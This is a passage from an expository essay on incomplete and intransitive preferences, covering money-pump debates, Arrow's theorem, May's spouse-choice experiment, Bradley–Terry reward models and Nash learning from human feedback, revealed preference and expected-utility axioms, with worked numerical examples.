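After Patricia has turned down the better-paid artist's career, she will always choose banking over the worse-paid artist's career, which looks to an observer like a preference. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader objects that an agent following Thornley's policy adds a new preference every time it faces options it can't compare, so its preferences become complete over time. Thornley accepts that this can happen, but only if the agent faces a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never occur.

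Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show it preferred hay. He also proves a limit on how many gaps in its preferences an agent can fill when it doesn't know what choices are coming and its decisions involve no chance events. The agent fills none if no new options appear, and otherwise the limit depends on the number of mutually incomparable options. A comment on Petersen's post objects that the agent may do all its gap-filling when it first picks a plan.

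Repeated fresh choices could reveal the difference. Suppose an agent always picks a better-paid career as an artist over a worse-paid one, but varies in its choice between banking and either of them. An agent that maximises a single number, and picks at random only when numbers are equal, can't behave this way, because it would have to give banking the same number as both artist's careers while giving those two careers different numbers.

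Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent whose preferences leave some pairs of options unranked should want to fill in the missing rankings. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

| Utility | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David choose pizza toppings as a single chooser, represented by two utility functions, one for each of them. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by swapping for anchovy first, they stay with mushroom.

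John and David could sign a contract beforehand under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only net effect is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which benefits both. If both men give up their vetoes, their shared ranking becomes complete, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

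Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto rule. If John and David know that they can swap anchovy for pepperoni later, they can accept anchovy now and make both trades. Wentworth answers that real agents usually don't know which trades will come. Thornley then suggests treating the unknown offers as part of a lottery. He also gives a case in which commitment doesn't help. Suppose Patricia picks art with probability p, and it is equally likely that people who picked banking will be offered art with a raise or that people who picked art will be offered banking with a bonus. Her chance of missing an improvement on what she picked is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

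So commitment helps when a chooser is short-sighted while trading and some offers are more likely than others. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chooser in their setup is short-sighted in this way, and that they assume John and David expect the same offers. Someone designing a simple agent might have good reason to give it a complete ranking. That doesn't make incomplete preferences inconsistent, since an agent with complete preferences can also gain from committing itself in advance.

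### An argument from lotteries

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears attack gaps without using trades at all. They start from two principles about which lotteries are better:

- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal Good:** if a lottery gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is better overall.

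Suppose a coin decides the careers of Patricia and a second person, Quentin.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia | artist | banker | artist with raise | banker |
| Quentin | banker | artist | artist | banker |

Quentin and Patricia each have an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but Lottery 2 includes Patricia's raise. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

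If the careers are incomparable, two artists, one with a small raise, seem neither better nor worse than one artist and one banker, and the same goes for two bankers. No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the principles or the claim that the careers are incomparable.

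In a multi-utility model, if we add up the two people's career scores, Lottery 1 always gives 33 on both functions. Lottery 2 averages 33.5 on the function that doubles meaning and 34 on the one that doubles pay, so the model ranks it higher and violates Negative Dominance. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, draws a different lesson from related results. He suggests keeping Negative Dominance and the gaps in the ranking, and giving up independence, the principle that mixing the same third lottery into two others shouldn't change which one a person prefers.

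Some egalitarians already reject Personal Good because it depends only on each person's chances, taken separately, and not on how equal the outcomes are, but this has little to do with incomparability. Someone who wants to keep the gaps in the ranking has a better reason to weaken Negative Dominance, and Tarsney and colleagues describe how to do so by considering every acceptable way of filling in the gaps. If art is at least as good as banking, two artists with one raise are better than either outcome of Lottery 1, and if banking is better, two bankers are. So however the gaps are filled, Lottery 2 has an outcome that is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1, although which outcome that is depends on how they are filled. This fits Broome's view well, and it seems to explain why Negative Dominance was appealing.

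The two principles also conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when every outcome is comparable, so at least one of them probably needs restricting anyway. Lederman hasn't committed to completeness. In *Pareto for the People*, a 2025 talk based on joint work with Jeremy Goodman, he gave a new argument that some situations are incomparable, even if we can rank every individual's level of well-being.

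### Which kind of consistency requires completeness

If "consistent" means that a chooser's comparisons never conflict, the chooser doesn't have to be able to compare every pair of options, a property called completeness. Comparisons conflict when a chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads from an option back to itself and at least one of them is a strict preference. Gustafsson doesn't assume completeness in his money-pump argument against such chains, although he does in his argument for full transitivity. Petersen cites a result by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that a set of comparisons is free of such chains exactly when some complete ranking preserves all of the comparisons.

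If a chooser's comparisons are transitive, the chooser can fill any single gap in either direction. Ranking art above banking would create a contradiction only if existing comparisons already implied that banking was at least as good as art, and then there would have been no gap. For a finite list of options, each consistent way of filling all the gaps can be represented by its own assignment of one number to each option.

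"Consistent" can also mean that a chooser has a settled verdict on every pair, which makes completeness part of the definition. John and colleagues need this sense when they require a regulator to identify the better of any two options. If a regulator only avoids conflicting comparisons, some single number will fit all its judgements, but those judgements don't determine which one. The committee that uses only Pareto dominance could adopt equal weights or count research double without reversing any of its judgements, and it would hire Brandt in the first case and Adler in the second.

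## Can several rankings be merged into one?

A regulator with several proxies usually starts with one ranking for each proxy. If it has to rank every pair of options, it needs a rule that merges those rankings into one. Some rules that look sensible don't produce a ranking, even when all the original rankings are complete and transitive.

### Three universities

Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, compares three universities on research, teaching and impact outside academia. Suppose the best university on each criterion gets 3 points, the next gets 2 and the last gets 1.

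| University | Research | Teaching | Outside impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

One natural rule is to rank one university above another if it is ahead on more criteria. A then beats B on research and outside impact, B beats C on research and teaching, and C beats A on teaching and outside impact. The rule decides every pair, but the results form a circle, so no single number per university can represent them. Political scientists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for voters in 1785.

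Adding up the points avoids the circle but leaves all three universities tied at 6. Weighting the criteria can make any of them the winner. If research counts double, A wins with 9 points to B's 8 and C's 7. If teaching counts double, B wins with 9 to C's 8 and A's 7, and if outside impact counts double, C wins. As with the hiring committee, we can't work out from the table which weights to use.

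Majority rules can give conflicting results even with two options. In another of Nurmi's examples, a voter compares candidates X and Y in three policy areas, using five criteria such as experience and negotiating skill. On three of the criteria, X is ahead in two of the three areas. On the other two criteria, Y is ahead in all three areas. If the voter first finds the winner on each criterion, X wins by three criteria to two. If the voter first finds the winner in each policy area, Y can win all three areas, each by three criteria to two. Nurmi concludes that the voter has no preference between the candidates. It seems enough to conclude, more weakly, that the voter hasn't yet decided whether to start with criteria or policy areas, since either order produces a winner.

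### Do people's own preferences form circles?

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that we should expect circular preferences when people choose by many criteria, and that utility theory can't describe such people even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical spouses:

| Spouse | Intelligence | Looks | Money |
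|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The students saw the spouses in pairs, at different times and labelled with randomly chosen letters, and had to pick one from each pair. The spouses' rankings on the three criteria match those in the university table, so someone who always picks the spouse who is better on most criteria will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

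Seventeen of the 62 students made those choices. None made the reverse circle, and the other 45 chose transitively. May took this as evidence that people follow the majority of criteria.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the results fit students who changed their minds between questions as well as students with settled circular preferences. Across all the students, x beat y by 39 to 23, y beat z by 57 to 5, and z beat x by 33 to 29. If each student had answered the three questions independently, with those proportions as the probabilities, we would expect about 19 students to produce May's circle and about one to produce the reverse. The actual counts, 17 and none, are close to that.

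Asking each person the same questions many times doesn't fully solve this. Suppose someone whose mood changes from day to day ranks the spouses x, y, z on a third of days, y, z, x on another third, and z, x, y on the rest. This person has a transitive ranking every day, but will choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each.

Later researchers have therefore compared whole models of choice. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants repeatedly chose between pairs of potential partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. Four models with transitive preferences fitted the choices better overall than four models that allowed intransitive preferences.

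Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, set out to produce circular preferences. One can design three lotteries so that the first usually pays more than the second, the second usually pays more than the third, and the third usually pays more than the first. With lotteries like these, they found that circular choices could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations based on transitive preferences with some randomness. Circular preferences may be uncommon in ordinary choices, but the right set of options seems to bring them out.

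### Arrow's theorem

Could a cleverer rule than majority always merge the criteria into a consistent ranking? Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for merging voters' rankings meets a short list of conditions. The mathematics is the same if criteria take the place of voters, as in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015). Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, at least two, each of which ranks all the options. No rule can satisfy all of the following:

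- **Consistent output:** the overall comparison is always a complete ranking.
- **Unrestricted input:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Unanimity:** if one option is ahead of another on every criterion, it is ahead overall.
- **Independence:** the overall order of two options depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
- **No dictator:** there is no single criterion that always decides the overall order of two options when they differ on it.

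Majority rule fails the condition of consistent output, as the university example shows. Adding up rank points fails independence. Suppose university C loses some good teachers and drops behind A on teaching. A now gets 2 points for teaching and has a total of 7, while B still has 6. A has moved ahead of B, although the two are in the same order on every criterion as before.

A lexicographic rule satisfies every condition except the one against dictators. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) describes a team of executives who decide this way. The top executive, who is the dictator, chooses between each pair of options and passes the choice to the second in command only when indifferent, and so on down the ranks. If each executive has a utility function, the team's choices are complete and transitive.

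The table of universities shows why the conditions conflict. A group of criteria is decisive if an option that is ahead on all of them is always ahead overall. Suppose research and teaching together are decisive.

1. B is ahead of C on research and teaching, so B is ahead of C overall.
2. Now compare A with C. A is ahead only on research. If A is ahead overall, research has prevailed over both other criteria.
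3. If A is not ahead of C overall, C is at least as good as A. Since B is better than C, transitivity makes B better than A. But B is ahead of A only on teaching, so teaching has prevailed over both other criteria.

Either way, the merged ranking follows one criterion on some pair when all the others disagree with it. By independence, it must do so whenever the criteria split the same way on that pair.

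The criterion then decides other pairs too. Suppose research alone can put A ahead of C. Suppose also that the order on research is A, C, B, and that C is ahead of both A and B on the other criteria. A is ahead of C overall because of research, and C is ahead of B by unanimity, so A is ahead of B by transitivity. This holds however teaching and outside impact order A and B, so research decides that pair as well. Repeating this step with different options shows that research decides every pair, which makes it a dictator.

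We assumed that research and teaching together are decisive. If they aren't, outside impact is a dictator. This is because all three criteria together are decisive by unanimity. The same argument, with research and teaching as one block and outside impact as the other, then shows that one of the blocks must be decisive. With more criteria, we can keep dividing the decisive group until only one criterion is left.

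*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) reviews weaker consistency conditions on choices and concludes that they help little. For example, we could require "better than" to be transitive but let ties be intransitive. Allan Gibbard showed that the dictator is then replaced by an oligarchy. This is a group of criteria that prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can block any verdict. If the oligarchy includes every criterion, no criterion has special power, but the rule can't put any of the three universities ahead of another.

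Nurmi uses a theorem by Nick Baigent to point out a separate problem. If a rule treats all criteria alike and respects unanimity, a small mistake in applying the criteria can change the choice more than a large mistake would, even if the rule always gives an answer.

### Fluids and carbohydrates

Kapeller, Schütz and Steinerberger (2013) argue in *The impossibility of rational consumer choice* that when consumers choose between goods that have several aspects with no common measure, the usual account of rational choice can lead to a paradox like Arrow's.

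John and colleagues rely on this argument in their reply to commentators, where they give the example of separate bodily systems for fluids and carbohydrates. They say there is no single scalar because these systems rank products differently.

Different rankings aren't enough for that conclusion. Here are three products with made-up but plausible contents:

| Product | Fluid (ml) | Carbohydrate (g) | Fluid + 5 × carbohydrate | Fluid + 20 × carbohydrate |
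|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Juice | 300 | 30 | 450 | 900 |
| Bread | 40 | 50 | 290 | 1,040 |

Ranking bread and water by carbohydrate gives the opposite order from ranking them by fluid, but an exchange rate between the two measures gives each product a single number. Water ranks first if a gram of carbohydrate is worth 5 ml of fluid, and bread ranks first if a gram is worth 20 ml. The rate may change as a person gets thirstier or hungrier, but at any given moment a single number can still rank the products.

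Economists make this kind of trade-off all the time. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who is indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Two apples are worth three oranges to this consumer, at least around those quantities, and one utility function can cover both goods. The paper's general point is that incommensurability holds between options, not between objectives, so a chooser with many objectives can still be able to compare every pair of options.

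John and colleagues say that these proxies are incommensurable. Even if there is no rate at which carbohydrate makes up for fluid, a single number could still represent the body's ranking. The body might follow a lexicographic rule, comparing options on fluid first and using carbohydrate only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce that rule when both are measured in whole units over a limited range.

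Arrow's theorem gives an impossibility only if the system uses just the order of the products on each measure, compares each pair without regard to other products, handles every possible combination of rankings, and lets neither measure dominate. A brain that worked like that couldn't always produce a complete ranking. Whether any brain does is an empirical question, and the existence of two regulatory systems doesn't answer it. Majority rule couldn't produce a circle here, because with only two measures a majority means both of them. When fluid and carbohydrate disagree, majority rule has no winner.

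Markey-Towler (2013), in *The Impossibility of Rational Consumer Choice*, rejects the comparison with Arrow. He argues that the consumer's problem differs mathematically from merging voters' preferences, so the theorem doesn't carry over as Kapeller and colleagues suppose, though he doesn't deny that rational choice is impossible in reality. He returned to the subject in *Why do I keep going in circles?* (2014), whose subtitle refers to another impossibility. That paper builds preferences over options from preferences over their characteristics.

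A voting rule must work for whatever preferences the citizens turn out to have, but a shopper with a fixed list of products and fixed measures faces only one combination of rankings, and this difference seems important. For any single combination, some complete ranking respects unanimity. None of the three universities Pareto dominates another, so all six ways of ordering them without ties respect unanimity. Arrow's theorem matters more to a regulator that has to apply the same rule to new candidates or new products every year.

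Kapeller and colleagues propose a way around this problem that draws on Herbert Simon and Amos Tversky. Simon argued that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Tversky described a procedure in which the chooser picks an aspect, eliminates every option that lacks it, and moves on to another. Suppose a student first requires at least 2 points for research, which eliminates C, and then at least 2 points for teaching, which eliminates A, leaving B. A student who starts with teaching and goes on to outside impact would eliminate A and then B, and pick C.

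If the order of the tests is fixed, Mandler's result about sequences of yes-or-no criteria applies, and a single number can again represent the choices. The consumer described by Kapeller and colleagues can escape the paradox, but only by making choices that such a number can represent.

### Using more than the order

Arrow's theorem assumes that each criterion supplies only an order. It doesn't apply to a weighted sum, which uses the sizes of the scores. A's lead of 9.0 to 1.0 on research can outweigh a narrow lead for B on teaching, and changing C's scores doesn't affect how A compares with B.

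To add scores from different criteria, we need to know how much a point of research is worth in points of teaching. Suppose we know that the gap between 1 and 2 on the research scale equals the gap between 2 and 3, and likewise for teaching, but we can't compare the two scales. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility then returns. The example of the three universities suggests why, since doubling every research score only changes the unit but turns a three-way tie into a win for A.

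Multiplying the scores can sometimes avoid this problem. If every score is positive and zero means "none at all", as it does for weight or income, changing the unit of one criterion multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The three universities each have a product of 6, and doubling all the research scores would give each of them 12. Someone still has to decide how much each criterion matters, for example by squaring the research score to give it more weight, but that decision no longer depends on the units.

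Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz (2024), in *Dimensions of Value*, use this framework to defend the principle that an option is better overall than any option it Pareto dominates. An apparent counterexample is sweetness, which improves a cake but spoils a soup. If sweetness is a dimension of good food, a sweeter soup can be better on that dimension, equal on the rest and worse overall. A defender can answer that sweetness is not a dimension of value, only a feature that is sometimes good. Hedden and Muñoz respond to the counterexamples in the literature by developing a view of what a dimension of value is. This matters for proxies because a regulator that rewards every increase in a measure treats it as a dimension of value, whether or not it is one.

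Justin D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2024), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, ask the same question about language. Whether one person is healthier than another depends on blood pressure, fitness, pain and much else, yet people use the word "healthier" without knowing any formula. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use voting theory to describe how the dimensions behind such a word could combine. If each dimension only ranked people, Arrow's theorem would threaten the idea that one person can be healthier overall than another, so it matters what else we can measure and compare.

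Often some dimensions have units and others supply only an order. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that plausible conditions on combining such mixed scales contradict one another. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), Hedden and Jacob Nebel reply that the theorem depends on too strict a view of what measurement allows, and that a more flexible view permits many ways of combining the dimensions.

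A regulator can also rely on rankings alone if they fit a certain pattern. Majority rule can't produce a circle if the number of criteria is odd, no criterion has ties, and every set of three options includes one that no criterion ranks last among the three. Suppose the options are a small, a medium and a large budget, and each criterion favours budgets closer to its own ideal size. No criterion then ranks the medium budget last, so the majority verdicts are transitive. The university table doesn't meet this condition, because each university comes last on one criterion.

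This kind of order has to hold across all the rankings that go into the rule. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers several people who each rank options on several dimensions. Even if people's rankings on each dimension are orderly in the way the budgets are, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant. The paper proposes accepting this and applying a lexicographic rule to the dimensions.

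The remaining alternative is to accept an incomplete ranking and, like Patricia with her careers, place one option above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable set of weights. If giving any one of the three criteria double weight is reasonable, A, B and C remain unranked, and the regulator will have to choose among them in some other way.

### When the rankings come from people

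Developers of language models face Arrow's original problem, which is to merge the rankings of different people rather than different criteria. In a common training method, human raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer one number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers.

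The usual way to fit the numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers x as:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 means about 73%.

Suppose a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, as in the university table. Every rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The formula fits these majorities only if A scores higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, each by ln 2, or about 0.69. These differences would add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero, so no scores can fit all three majorities.

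A computer will fit scores to these comparisons anyway. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one. If raters compare A with B more often than the other pairs, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. That order contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. It depends on how often each pair was shown, just as the winning university depended on which criterion counted double.

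The formula can also fail when the majority preferences don't form a circle. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula implies that about 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no scores fit all three percentages. Scores that rank A above B and B above C would still match the majority's preference in every pair, whereas no scores can do that when the preferences form a circle.

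In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), Kaizhao Liu, Qi Long, Zhekun Shi, Weijie Su and Jiancong Xiao proved that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences exactly when they contain no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that, if raters' rankings are random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three raters and three answers, that probability is 1 in 18.

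The random model treats every ranking as equally likely, but almost all real raters prefer a correct answer to gibberish, and agreement like that makes circles rarer. A large set of answers may well contain a circle somewhere, but if it involves only a few answers of similar quality, a reward model loses little accuracy by leaving it out. The theorem shows that a perfect fit is very unlikely under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how bad the best fit is.

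May's students are a real example of a group with circular majority preferences. Most preferred x to y, most preferred y to z, and most preferred z to x. But this circle depended on the 17 students whose own choices were circular. Among the other 45, y beat x by 23 to 22, x beat z by 29 to 16, and y beat z by 40 to 5, so the majority votes ranked y first, x second and z last.

### Training without a score for each answer

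Rémi Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a method that doesn't need a score for each answer. They fit a model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first to the second. They then train the language model towards a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and try to win the rater's preference, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

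In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, this strategy wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B, and two-thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages to one half. The same is true against a rival that always gives B or always gives C. A model that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with C.

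*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) uses random mixtures in a similar way. It shows that Arrow's other conditions become compatible if the options include every lottery over the original ones and preferences need not be transitive. The group's preferences must then be a kind of sum of the individuals' preferences, much as in a theorem by John Harsanyi, except that the sum can't take into account how strongly an individual prefers one outcome to another. The paper opens with a passage in which Fishburn says he long ago stopped understanding why transitivity should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory.

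Ranking by score and choosing by equilibrium can give very different results. Suppose we treat May's three spouses as answers and his students as raters. With every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula ranks options by their total number of wins, so y comes first with 80, followed by x with 68 and z with 38. In the equilibrium, each option's share is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. Those margins are 52 for y over z, 16 for x over y and 4 for z over x, so x is chosen about 72% of the time, z about 22% and y about 6%. Although y has the highest score, it is rarely chosen in the equilibrium. It gets most of its wins against z, which it beats by a wide margin, and it loses clearly to x.

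Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is a mixture exactly when no single answer beats every other by a majority. They regard this as an advantage, because the model then keeps giving some answers that only a minority likes best. A maximiser whose options are all tied could also pick among them in any proportions, so the mixture alone doesn't show that the system isn't maximising a single number. But when only two answers are available, the equilibrium is to give the majority's favourite every time. With May's students as raters, the system would choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, and no assignment of one number to each answer could reproduce those choices.

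## Why does economics describe a person by one utility number?

A group of raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each rater's own preferences are consistent. Economists usually assume that a single person's preferences don't form such a cycle, and they describe that person by giving each option one utility number. Their view of what the number measures has changed twice.

### From pleasure to choice

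In 1789, Jeremy Bentham understood utility as a tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. He thought one could estimate the value of a pleasure from its intensity, duration, certainty and so on, and add up the values. On this view the quantity comes first, and people's choices follow from it.

By the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto had argued that the theory of demand doesn't need a quantity of pleasure. What people buy depends only on how they rank the bundles of goods they can afford, so utility became an ordinal index.

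In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what people buy. If someone buys one bundle when they could have afforded another, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second. An economist using this approach observes a person's choices, checks whether they are consistent and, if so, works out utility numbers that the person could have been maximising. The economist infers these numbers from the choices, so the person need not feel or calculate anything that corresponds to them.

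### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose a shopper buys two goods, and let (4, 2) mean four units of the first and two of the second. The shopper makes two trips, at different prices:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Other bundle | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | (2, 4) | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | (4, 2) | 8 |

No utility function that ranks larger bundles higher fits both purchases. On the first trip, the shopper chose (4, 2) but could have afforded (3, 4), which costs exactly 10. So (4, 2) is at least as good as (3, 4), which is better than (2, 4) because it contains more. On the second trip, the shopper could have afforded (4, 3), so by the same reasoning (2, 4) is better than (4, 2). This argument requires the assumption that more is better, because a shopper who found all bundles equally good could have bought anything.

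Samuelson's test compared two bundles at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains, so that if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, no purchase may reveal a preference for C over A. Economists now mostly use a version that allows ties, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard definition: if a chain of purchases reveals that A is at least as good as B, the person never buys B when A would have cost strictly less.

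Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function fits all of them. To see what such a function looks like, suppose the shopper had bought (6, 2) on the second trip, which also costs 10. That reveals (6, 2) to be better than (4, 2). At the first trip's prices (6, 2) would have cost 14, which was out of reach, so there is no contradiction. This function fits both purchases:

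u(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b + 2

On the first trip, 2a + b can't exceed the budget of 10, so u can't either, and (4, 2) reaches 10. On the second trip, a + 2b can't exceed 10, so u can't exceed 12, and (6, 2) reaches 12. Each purchase contributes one expression, the cost of a bundle at that trip's prices, adjusted by constants. Afriat showed that suitable constants exist whenever the purchases satisfy GARP.

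Many other functions would fit the same two purchases. Dean's proof of a similar result starts from observed choices that rank only some pairs of options, then uses a theorem about orderings to rank the rest. The economist's method makes the ranking complete, so a shopper who passes the test may still be unable to compare many bundles, as Patricia couldn't compare her two careers.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed a score, the critical cost efficiency index. Suppose we count a bundle as strictly preferred only to alternatives that cost less than a fraction e of what the person spent. The score is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. The shopper who fails the test scores 0.8, because each rejected bundle cost 8 out of the 10 spent. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets a score below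 1 to mean that the person pays more than they need to for the utility they get. On this reading, the shopper may be wasting up to 20% of the budget.

### Utility for lotteries

An ordinal index can describe choices among known outcomes, but it doesn't determine how someone ranks lotteries over those outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that one number per outcome is enough for that too, if the person's ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms:

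- **Completeness and transitivity**, as before, but now for lotteries.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.
- **Independence:** X is at least as good as Y exactly when a mixture of X with a third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of Y with it. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one.)

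The theorem states that there is then a function u on outcomes such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility:

Σ P(outcome in X) × u(outcome) ≥ Σ P(outcome in Y) × u(outcome)

The person choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Completeness and transitivity put the lotteries over these cities in order. Continuity means that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to this person as Bangkok for certain. If Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0, Bangkok's number is the chance of Cardiff in that lottery, so an 80% chance gives Bangkok 0.8. If the person likes Bangkok only slightly more than Amsterdam, its number might be 0.1.

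Independence lets us replace Bangkok with its equivalent inside any other lottery. If Bangkok is worth 0.8, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is as good as a 40% chance of Cardiff, since half of 80% is 40%. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of Cardiff this way, and that chance is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

These utilities are cardinal. We can add a constant to all of them or multiply them all by a positive number, but other transformations would change how some lotteries compare. Bangkok's utility of 0.8 is based on which gambles the person would accept, not on Bentham's quantity of pleasure. Someone who enjoyed Bangkok just as much but disliked risk might give it 0.9.

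### Dropping one axiom at a time

Without completeness, we need a set of utility functions, as in Patricia's case. If we drop transitivity, we can still give a number to each pair of options. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) does this with a function v(x, y) that is positive when the person prefers x to y. Ordinary utility is the special case in which v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

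Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains without continuity. Each outcome gets a list of numbers. The person averages each entry over the probabilities and compares the resulting lists in dictionary order. Suppose someone puts survival first and money second:

- Surviving with £100 is (1, 100).
- Surviving with £1 is (1, 1).
- Dying is (0, 0).

A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of death and £100 otherwise averages (0.999999, 99.9999), where the first number is the chance of survival and the second is the expected pounds. It is worse than £1 for certain, and so is the same gamble with any smaller risk of death above zero. Continuity fails because no mixture of £100 and death is better than £1.

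Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so this is the lexicographic plane again, and no single number can represent the ranking. If probabilities came only in whole percentages, a weighted sum could represent it, as with whole-number scores.

People who cross a busy road to save a pound don't seem to rank outcomes this way. But it is hard to show that someone who did would be inconsistent. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but for continuity it offers only an argument that is almost a money pump. Continuity, like order-density, is the condition that lets a real number represent the ranking, and it looks less like a requirement of consistency than the other conditions do.

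Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | £1 million for certain | 10% chance of £5 million, 89% chance of £1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of £1 million | 10% chance of £5 million |

Many people take the certain £1 million in Choice 1 and the chance of £5 million in Choice 2. Expected utility can't fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(£1 million) to be larger than 0.10 × u(£5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

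Rank-dependent theories, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, can fit this pattern. They apply a function w to the chance of getting at least a given outcome, so an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks in the lottery. Let w(p) = p², and let nothing, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In Choice 1, the certain million scores 1. In the other option, £5 million has a weight of 0.10² = 0.01 and £1 million has a weight of 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701, for a total score of 0.9901. In Choice 2, the scores are 0.11² = 0.0121 and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the second option scores higher. Each lottery still has one number, and the ranking is complete and transitive, but the number is no longer the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

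### A threshold rule that goes in circles

All these theories except the pairwise one assume transitivity, but an ordinary shopping rule can violate it. For example, a shopper might choose the product with the higher quality score unless the scores differ by 5 or less, in which case they choose the cheaper one.

| Product | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 8 | 3 |

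X and Y are 4 points apart, so the shopper takes X, which is cheaper. Y and Z are also 4 points apart, so the shopper takes Y, which is cheaper than Z. But Z is 8 points better than X, so the shopper takes Z over X, and the preferences form a cycle.

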